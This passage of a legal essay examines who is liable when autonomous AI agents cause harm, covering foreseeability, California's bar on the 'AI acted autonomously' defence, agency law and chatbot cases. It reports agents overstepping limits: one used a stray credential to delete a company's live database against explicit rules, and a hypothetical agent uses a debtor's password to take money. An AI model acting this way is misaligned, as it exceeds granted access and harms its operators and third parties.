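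American lawyers have noticed the same problem. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Lavy's practical answer is that "in the real world there's a user" who decided to deploy the AI, and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. This is a good answer to a defendant who blames the machine, but it doesn't help a claimant when the decision to deploy was reasonable.

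The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less satisfied with the law than the Taskforce was. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the committee found gaps that would leave people harmed by AI without redress. It also objected that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who may have fewer resources and be worse placed to prevent harm. The two bodies do not directly contradict each other, since the Taskforce described the existing law and the committee recommended changes to it. The committee's complaint was mainly about scattered regulation and opaque systems, so it is weak evidence that a judge would find the chain of responsibility broken.

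### California bars the defence

California has dealt with the argument in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which has applied since January 2026 and is reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The Assembly committee thought this covered everything from search engines to the most advanced models. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a court does not have to measure how autonomous an agent is before applying the section.

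Clause (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers developers, deployers and users. The clause applies to civil claims, not prosecutions, and does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty, broke it, and caused the injury.

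Clause (c) still lets a defendant raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility for a loss among several parties. A deployer may therefore argue that the developer sold it a defective agent, or that the plaintiff ignored a warning.

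The legislature was ruling out a defence that hardly anyone had tried. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025), and the Assembly committee called it "theoretical" and unlikely to succeed. Both analyses relied on a Canadian example. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to ask before travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. The case shows that a tribunal can firmly reject the argument, but a chatbot that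 misstates a refund policy has far less autonomy than an agent that makes plans and moves money.

The committees wanted the law settled early. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, did not want to wait through decades of litigation, and complained that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace. The Senate committee reasoned that people are careful when they face liability, and that immunity removes this incentive. The Assembly committee summed up the principle as "humans are on the hook for harms they cause".

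Industry groups opposed the bill. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told the Assembly committee that it risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill removed one defence and did not change the basis of liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce raised a narrower and better objection in a joint letter to the Senate committee. They accepted the aim of stopping defendants from blaming the AI, but feared that a court might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others.

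Both committees analysed the 28 April 2025 version of the bill and summarised it as a bar with no list of exceptions. Clause (c) of the law now in force covers the same three subjects as the industry letter. Does that clause allow a defendant to make the barred argument after all?

The legislative history gives some support to a strict reading. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which expected AI's autonomy to complicate causation and lead defendants to argue that the AI "acted unforeseeably". The Judiciary Committee called that argument "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". A plaintiff could quote this to a judge, but the remark concerned a version without clause (c), and the enacted text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. A judge would probably give more weight to the statute's words.

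The two clauses can work together if a court separates a general excuse from evidence about a particular act. "The agent made its own decision" is true of almost everything an agent does, and clause (b) bars it. "AI agents are unpredictable, so we could not have foreseen this" is the same excuse in different words, and a company that knows its agent is unpredictable has a reason to watch it more closely. But clause (c) appears to allow evidence that the company had tested the agent on thousands of similar tasks, that the agent had never done anything of this sort, and that nobody in the industry had reported such behaviour, even though the agent's autonomy partly explains why the act was surprising.

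On this reading, California's position is close to the Taskforce's. Under both, the defendant loses if it can show only that the agent chose the act, but may win if a reasonable person would not have expected an act of that kind.

A defendant might use the phrase "person or entity" to argue that a jury should assign a share of the fault to the AI itself. Allowing this would reduce the plaintiff's damages by an amount nobody would pay, and it would bring back much of what clause (b) removed. A court should reject the argument because an AI agent cannot be a party to a lawsuit or pay damages.

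### Tools that make choices

California's rule applies only in California. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts warn existing US law may not cover rogue agents.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sees no such difficulty. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 and promised to keep objecting throughout his chairmanship. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed that it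 had followed its instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) also reports that he holds the human operators accountable.

Ferguson was describing how he would enforce the law, and as Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision backs his remarks. They also fit some incidents better than others. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had a problem with a credential, the digital equivalent of a key. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

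So that agent did not simply do what its user had asked, but it stayed within the access that people had left open to it, and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Brinsa concludes that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do, whatever its instructions say. This is a stronger reason for holding humans responsible than Ferguson's, because it still applies when an agent disobeys.

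Ferguson has not always favoured holding AI companies liable. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa reports his view that the provider of a lawful product should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. This is consistent with the knife example, since the wrongdoer in both cases is a human customer. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan adds that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not.

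A court can reject the defence that the machine acted on its own without treating an AI agent as a simple tool. The legal scholars Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They want to analyse what machines do while keeping responsibility tied to human control, and they argue that liability must ultimately fall on a human or an organisation with legal personality.

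Gervais and Nay go further and argue for attributing intention to an agent without making it a legal person. This could matter in claims that require a state of mind, such as deceit. Freshfields reports the Taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if a developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about the truth, and also intended somebody to believe it. If a chatbot invents a falsehood that no human had in mind, the claimant may have no human intention to prove.

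Intention has never been enough to break the chain of responsibility, though a defendant might argue that an agent's intentions make its act more like a person's. In *Haynes*, the boy intended to throw the stone at the horses, and the trainees intended to take the yacht. A court could accept that an agent had an aim, in whatever sense software has aims, and still hold liable the company that gave it access to the means.

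### The agent that found the password

In the original version of the invoice example, the firm asked only for payment, and the agent chose to use the debtor's password. Suppose the debtor sues for negligence and can show that the firm owed it a duty of care. The table shows how the firm's likely arguments would fare.

| The firm's argument | England, on the Taskforce's view | California |
|---|---|---|
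| The agent chose to use the password, and we did not | Unlikely to succeed; like a child's choice, the agent's choice does not usually break the chain | Barred by clause (b) |
| Nobody could have expected an agent to do this kind of thing | Could defeat the claim | Allowed by clause (c), if the evidence concerns this kind of act |
| The software company should have made the agent ask first | May bring in another defendant, but does not excuse the firm's own carelessness | Allowed, as evidence of another's fault |
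| The debtor was careless to send us its password | May reduce the damages but cannot remove liability | Allowed, as evidence of the debtor's fault |

The firm would have to rely mainly on the second argument, which the facts make difficult. It gave the agent an open instruction, a web browser and years of email, and did not tell it to send only polite reminders. The PocketOS agent had used a credential from an unrelated file to get past an obstacle. If the firm started using its agent after that incident became known, the debtor can argue that a reasonable business would have expected something similar. The firm can answer that deleting a database by mistake is different from entering someone else's account and taking money. A judge would then have to decide how broadly to describe the "kind" of act that the firm should have foreseen.

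## Does it matter that nobody could predict what the agent would do?

It matters a great deal if nobody could have predicted the kind of harm the agent did, and much less if nobody could have predicted how the agent would do it. But a "kind" of harm can be defined broadly or narrowly. The injured person's lawyer will describe the harm broadly, so that it sounds like something everyone knew about, while the defendant's lawyer will add details until it sounds like a freak accident. English judges have had to choose between such descriptions since 1961, when the Privy Council made foreseeability the test for remoteness.

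### Oil, paraffin, cyanide and a rotten boat

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made some enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn on open water, and let the welders carry on. Molten metal then set light to some floating waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

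In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the Privy Council held that the company chartering a ship did not have to pay for a fire that broke out in oil the ship had spilled. The trial judge had found that the company could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. It could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, as it did, but the Privy Council treated fouling and fire as different kinds of damage. Under the earlier English rule, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not.

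In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps inside to explore. The lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords decided for the boy. Although nobody would have expected an explosion, a child might have been expected to burn himself on a paraffin lamp. Lord Reid said that the accident came from "a known source of danger", and that the unpredictable way it happened was no defence.

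*Doughty v Turner* (1964) is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. A factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide. It slid in without splashing anyone, but a minute or two later the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Nobody had known the material would react this way. The Court of Appeal held that the company was not liable, although it could have foreseen a splash, which would also have caused burns. Doughty would have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", just as the boy in *Hughes* would have lost if the House of Lords had described his as "injury from an explosion".

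In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left an abandoned boat on the grass beside some flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and broke his back. The Court of Appeal thought the council should have foreseen a child falling through the rotten planks, but not this accident. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves, and said that nobody should underestimate children's "ingenuity in finding unexpected ways of doing mischief". He added that the council admitted it should have removed the boat to prevent the lesser accident, and that doing so would have prevented both at no extra cost.

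Lord Hoffmann's remark about ingenuity applies well to AI agents, which people use partly because the agents find methods that nobody specified. But the boys in *Hughes* and *Jolley* had suffered serious physical injuries, and Abungu cites both cases as examples of UK courts being generous on remoteness to claimants with personal injuries. A claimant who has lost only money cannot count on the same generosity.

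### Three descriptions of the overdue invoices

The agent in the invoice example found a debtor's password in an old email and used it to transfer the money. The table describes this harm at three levels of generality.

| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable firm have foreseen it? | Effect on the debtor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses this password, from this email, to empty this account | Almost certainly not | Fails |
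| The agent gets into somebody's account without permission and takes money | Depends on what people knew about agents at the time | Could go either way |
| The agent causes somebody financial loss | Yes | Passes this test |

Among the older cases, *Hughes* rules out the first description, because the boy won although nobody could have foreseen the sequence of events. *The Wagon Mound* counts against the last. The company could have foreseen the fouling, which was damage to property, but it did not have to pay for the fire, so "damage to property" was not specific enough.

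There is still room for argument over descriptions in the middle. "Misuse of a password that nobody gave the agent" would cover both the invoice case and the PocketOS agent's deletion of a live database, while "theft from a customer's account" would cover only the invoice case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for acts of an unforeseeable kind also leaves a judge to choose how broadly to describe the act.

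Lord Hoffmann's point about removing the boat suggests a way to choose. Suppose the firm should have cleared old passwords out of the mailbox because an agent might log in where it had no business. That precaution would also have prevented the transfer, so the firm can hardly defend itself by saying that the agent used the password in an unusual way. But if the firm's only mistake was failing to check the agent's arithmetic, the missing precaution would have guarded against overcharging, which is a different kind of harm from an unauthorised login.

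The debtor would also need a reason why the firm owed it a duty, however the loss is described and even if it was easy to foresee. As Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*, American law recognises no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, and English law is similarly cautious.

### Unpredictability by design

Abungu argues that developers should bear the consequences of unpredictability because they chose it. The argument starts from the observation that engineers often define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the beans come from.

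The developer of a language model makes a similar decision about what to leave out when it picks a network with billions of interacting parameters, for its accuracy, over a decision tree or written rules that people could follow. It gives up more control if it uses reinforcement learning, where it specifies a reward but not how the model should obtain it. Abungu concludes that an agent's opacity and autonomy both result from commercial and technical choices, and that a developer should not be able to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it engineered.

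American courts have sometimes moved the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made proof difficult, and Abungu wants them to do the same in cases about AI agents. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his.

One objection is that unpredictability is a property of complex systems. Abungu replies that developers could reduce it considerably if they gave predictability more weight in their designs. This is only partly convincing, because a more predictable design, such as a decision tree, cannot read years of correspondence and negotiate a payment plan. Developers of a general-purpose agent can realistically choose only whether to sell it, and with what access and safeguards, but they still bear responsibility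 for those choices. Although Abungu does not take the argument this far, it also applies to the firm with the overdue invoices, which chose an agent when it could have used a clerk.

Abungu also rejects the argument that a developer's design must be reasonable because its competitors use the same kind of network, since courts have often found a whole industry's custom to be careless.

### A question for the judge or for the jury?

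Foreseeability bears on three questions in an American negligence case: whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. The judge decides the first, and a jury usually decides the other two. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a woman some distance away. Justice Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Justice Andrews thought that everyone owes a general duty of care, and that foreseeability is part of proximate cause, which the jury decides.

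States still disagree about whether a duty of care depends on foreseeability. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. According to Abungu, judges in New York look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer may be able to end a lawsuit before a jury hears it.

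Abungu would therefore change how courts decide whether a developer owes a duty of care. Judges in states like New York would ask only whether the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended) of the developer's autonomous agent had caused a personal injury. In states like Iowa, judges would presume a duty unless extraordinary considerations, such as national security, defeated that presumption.

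In one of the article's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Today, the developer might persuade a New York judge that nobody could have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, the developer would have to make that argument to the jury, which would still decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the death was a foreseeable result of any carelessness. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help the debtor.

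The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would make the change at a later stage. Abungu reports that Weil wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability when they decide proximate cause, and to hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk. A court could adopt both proposals. Abungu's would get more plaintiffs to a jury, where they might still lose, and Weil's would make it easier for them to win there. Weil's would not help a plaintiff whose case the judge had already dismissed.

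Even then, many plaintiffs would lose because they could not prove a breach of duty. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own work, explains that an injured person has to identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, not building or deploying the system does not count. This is one reason he favours strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

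Herbosch thinks that existing negligence law can already cope with unpredictability, because a defendant needs to foresee only a category of harm. A deployer knows that an agent will sometimes be wrong, so using one is like taking any other risk. The question is whether the risk was reasonable, and Herbosch looks for the answer in a formula from an American case of 1947, *United States v Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

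B < P × L

Suppose the firm could clear old passwords out of its mailbox for £300 of staff time. If there is a one in fifty chance that the agent will misuse a password, and the typical loss would be £40,000, the expected loss is £800. That is more than £300, so the firm should clear the mailbox. The one in fifty chance covers every way the agent might misuse a password, so the firm doesn't have to guess which one will happen. But somebody does have to estimate that chance, and for a new kind of agent the estimate may be little better than a guess.

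Herbosch's confidence depends on the assumption that current AI is limited to specific tasks, with readily identifiable harms such as an incorrect analysis or a car crash. Herbosch concedes that this may change as agents become more autonomous. Agents that can browse the web, use email and make payments are now common, and the harms they could cause are too varied for a short list, so the concession already matters.

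### Does foreseeing some misbehaviour mean foreseeing everything?

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, takes the broadest view of foreseeability. Lior thinks misuse and malfunction raise few problems, but alignment failures are harder because experts constantly warn about them while hardly anyone can predict a specific one. For these failures, the article recommends asking only whether the general type was foreseeable, since AI companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. Otherwise, companies could use the alignment problem as an excuse to avoid liability altogether. Lior cites the thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophic harm is foreseeable.

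But if a general warning of that sort is enough, a developer has foreseen every harm from a misdirected payment to the end of the world, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Abungu takes a related objection about deterrence from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating: liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate.

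Abungu replies that developers can take general precautions, such as using more transparent models, without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Abungu adds that a broad category at the duty stage does not settle the case, because the jury can still find that the developer was careful or that the harm was too far removed from the risk.

The second reply is better, and an example that Abungu borrows from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi helps to explain why. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally careless, because both expose other people to the same range of dangers. That wide range includes most kinds of collision, but not a passenger's food poisoning.

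An agent with access to a mailbox full of passwords also creates dangers such as unauthorised logins, wrong payments and leaked correspondence. Those dangers do not include a debtor having a heart attack on opening a polite reminder. Lior's version is weaker because it isn't tied to a precaution. Knowing that AI can be misaligned does not tell a firm what to do, except perhaps to avoid AI, which the law does not require.

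### What a published incident changes, and for whom

The owners of two ships at the wharf brought a second lawsuit over the fire in Sydney Harbour. This time the evidence was that a qualified ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire on water, though only in rare conditions. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the Privy Council held the same company liable because the risk was small but real and the company had no good reason to run it. Lord Reid suggested that the wharf's owners had not tried to prove that the fire was foreseeable in the first case because their own manager had let the welding continue. If a ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, perhaps the manager should have too. A debtor who emailed its password to a creditor might likewise hesitate to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

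Courts judge negligence by the knowledge available when the defendant acted. In 1947 an anaesthetist at an English hospital gave two men spinal injections from glass ampoules that the hospital had stored in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks, and it paralysed both men. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, because nobody knew of this danger in 1947. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". But a textbook had described the danger in 1951, and he added that a hospital still storing ampoules this way after such a warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

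Published AI incidents make a given kind of harm easier to foresee, and they also influence how broadly a court is likely to describe it. A company that gave an agent wide access in 2024 could say that it had never heard of an agent using a credential it had come across. That would be harder to say after the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, and harder still once Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A company could still argue that its own incident differed from a single earlier one. But after a dozen incidents in which agents used credentials that nobody had given them, each for a different purpose, "misuse of a credential" becomes the natural description of the risk.

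The harmful event can also be evidence. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses how a jury might estimate the risk a developer took. He says the way a system failed can show what its makers should have known when they deployed it, but warns against reading too much into the failure, because they did not know the system would fail in that particular way.

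Developers can know things about an agent that users don't, because they see their own test results and receive complaints from many customers. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a case about a factory worker's cancer, an English judge said that an employer must "keep reasonably abreast" of developing knowledge, and that an employer who knows more than average may have to take more than average precautions. If courts treat AI developers similarly, a developer that had seen an agent misuse passwords in testing could not defend itself by saying that the rest of the industry didn't know about the problem.

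Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people should not have to foresee harmful AI behaviour at all. Humans predict each other fairly well because they share a biology and much of their experience, and they wrongly expect machines that sound human to behave like humans too. An office manager may assume that an agent that writes like a courteous clerk will behave like one, and so won't log in to a customer's account.

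The developers who could discover these tendencies have little incentive to look for them, which is the paradox in Rane's title. A test that reveals a danger can later become evidence against the company that ran it. Negligence law partly corrects for this by holding a company to what a reasonable developer would have known, so it cannot protect itself simply by not testing. Rane also wants regulators to require developers to run tests and publish the results.

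Warnings can pass a developer's knowledge on to its customers. Herbosch would demand more care from a better-informed deployer, especially one with relevant expertise. A warning that "this agent can make mistakes" is almost useless, because it is as general as "some financial loss" and gives the firm nothing specific to guard against. If the firm had been warned that "this agent may use any password it can find" and still connected the agent to its old email, it could hardly call the debtor's loss unforeseeable, and the developer could argue that it had met its own responsibility. However, Herbosch points out that people who see too many warnings start to ignore them, so developers cannot simply add one for every possibility.

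A small firm that never read about any of these incidents could still be liable, because a court would ask what a reasonable business of that size would have known. Such a business probably wouldn't study technical reports on AI safety tests, but it would read the setup instructions for software that can spend its money, and it would probably notice when break-ins by AI agents reached the national news.

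## When is the principal liable however the agent came to act?

If a shop assistant carelessly injures a customer, the shop has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the assistant well. Lawyers call this kind of rule "attribution" because it treats one party's act as another's. The customer doesn't need to show that the shop could have foreseen the accident, and the shop can't argue that the assistant's decision broke the chain of responsibility.

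The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts does not extend to AI agents, but a business is usually responsible for what its AI tells customers and bound by the contracts its software makes. A hospital still owes its duty to patients when it leaves a diagnosis to software. The European Union is also about to make developers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness.

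### Why an AI agent is not an employee

Vicarious liability, the rule that makes the shop pay, applies only when another person has committed a legal wrong. Mandagere explains that an AI agent cannot be that person because it has no legal personality. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human who misuses an agent. If a clerk at the firm with the overdue invoices carelessly gave the agent the wrong debtor's name, the firm would be liable for the clerk's mistake.

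If the clerk had personally used the debtor's password to collect the money, the debtor could probably have sued the firm without proving that the firm itself was careless. Oddly, the debtor has to prove this when the agent does the same thing. Schneier (2026) warns in *AI and Liability* that a business would then have two reasons to replace its staff with AI, since the AI would be cheaper and would also absolve the employer of mistakes. Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

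American law currently excludes software from agency relationships by definition. The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Software cannot give legal consent, and a comment to section 1.04 excludes computer programs from being principals or agents. Kolt points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support and does not mention earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if people use it in the same way. Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law to AI agents may grow stronger as they become more autonomous.

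The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks instead that a principal is not liable for what an agent does outside both its actual authority (what the principal allowed) and its apparent authority (what the principal led outsiders to believe it had allowed). Agency law would therefore stop helping when an AI system went beyond its user's direction, which is when the hardest questions arise. This objection is strong for contracts but weaker for injuries caused by employees. If a delivery driver speeds and hits someone on the way to a customer, the employer is liable even though it never authorised the speeding.

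Kolt finds agency law useful mainly as a source of questions. Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The questions include which websites it may use, whether there are unstated limits, when it should report back or ask for consent, and whether it may delegate part of the work to another agent. Lawyers and economists have long studied such problems between humans, but their usual solutions may not transfer well, because a bonus does not motivate software and a person cannot easily monitor thousands of rapid actions.

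*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper, argues that the company providing the AI should be the legal agent. In its example, software from an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, pitches new authors' books to publishers. A subagent of LitAI must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The software cannot be a subagent because an AI agent has no assets and its developer's instructions override the author's. LitAI would therefore be the author's agent and fully responsible for what the software did.

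A US court has accepted a similar idea. In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, who had delegated to it part of the traditional job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones would "potentially gut" anti-discrimination law. The agent here is Workday, a company that can pay damages, and the federal statutes count an employer's agent as an employer. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

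Agency law may still miss some of a developer's influence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that secretly configures a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The user is nominally the principal, but the developer also steers the agent. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and wants to adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.

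### Detours and frolics

Even a human employee can stray too far for the employer to be liable. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse-drawn cart knocked down a man crossing a London street, and the cart's owner argued that his servant had no business in that part of the city. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is responsible if a servant on the master's business makes a detour to visit a friend, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The jury decided for the injured man.

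An employee's disobedience alone does not free the employer from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses, but it still had to pay when one of them did so and caused a crash, because he was doing his job, even if badly. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

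If courts applied this test to AI agents, most straying would count as a detour, because current agents seldom act for purposes of their own. The agent that used the debtor's password was collecting the firm's debts, which would arguably still have been the firm's business if the firm had asked only for an up-to-date ledger. Much like the bus driver, the PocketOS agent, which deleted a live database, broke explicit rules while trying to get past an obstacle in its assigned work. A frolic would look more like the high-autonomy story in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, where the AI hacks bank accounts to increase its own influence.

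Principals would therefore be liable for much more than they are under negligence law. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, and an AI agent cannot commit one. According to The Regulatory Review, O'Keefe and several coauthors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. They want agents to refuse illegal orders, but under their proposal a court could also treat an agent's breach of duty as the required wrong and attribute it to the principal.

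### Statements

Air Canada argued in the bereavement fare case that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the information it gave, as it was for every other page. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identified this reply as one of the decision's two key passages.

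Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners lists the elements as a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The law firm Dentons reports that the tribunal found the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded $650.88 in damages. But the tribunal made this finding without investigating how the mistake had happened, and the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The requirement to prove carelessness did little to protect the airline. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

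The Munich regional court went further in LG München I (2026), a decision of 28 May about the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. Two publishing companies complained about the summary that appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publishers' business practices as dubious. It also linked them to an unrelated company, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

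Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and did not have to act until somebody notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Readers could follow the links to check a summary, but that made no difference because the summary was a complete statement in itself.

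The software's independence made Google's position worse because it left Google no one else to blame. An ordinary search result has another author whom an injured company can sue, but no website had made this accusation. The Munich court observed that a rule limited to obvious violations would leave a gap in protection for victims of false statements whose illegality was harder to spot.

News reports such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) described Google as liable, but the publishers won an order to stop most of the statements, not compensation. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, which a claim for damages would normally require.

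Four days later a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over Google-style AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, reports that the Berlin judges saw the summaries as information from other websites, with the operator providing only the technical framework. The firm finds this approach closer to how AI search works. That may be true of a faithful summary, but it is much less persuasive when the summary makes a connection found in none of its sources. The two courts also applied different areas of law, so both decisions could be right.

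The Hangzhou Internet Court in China seems to have reached the opposite result from the Canadian tribunal. A user, Liang, asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested he sue in that court. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, reports that the court did not regard the chatbot as the provider's agent, representative or messenger. The court also found that the provider had not used the chatbot to communicate an intention to pay, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise.

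The court also rejected liability for the false information itself. It classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The company had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's normal methods to improve accuracy. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that Liang had shown no actual harm, because the invented campus had not affected his later decisions. Neither side appealed.

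The Canadian and Chinese decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Moffatt lost money after believing a plausible answer from an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. Liang asked a general chatbot about a university that its provider didn't run, and tried to enforce a promise that few people would have taken seriously, despite having lost nothing. A Chinese court might well decide differently if a company's customer service agent misquoted the company's prices. CTILS notes that the Hangzhou judges expected more care from AI services in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

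### Contracts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that no human had reviewed. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its normal price information. B2C2's trading program then used an extreme price that its programmer had set for such emergencies, and sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The buyers were also trading automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

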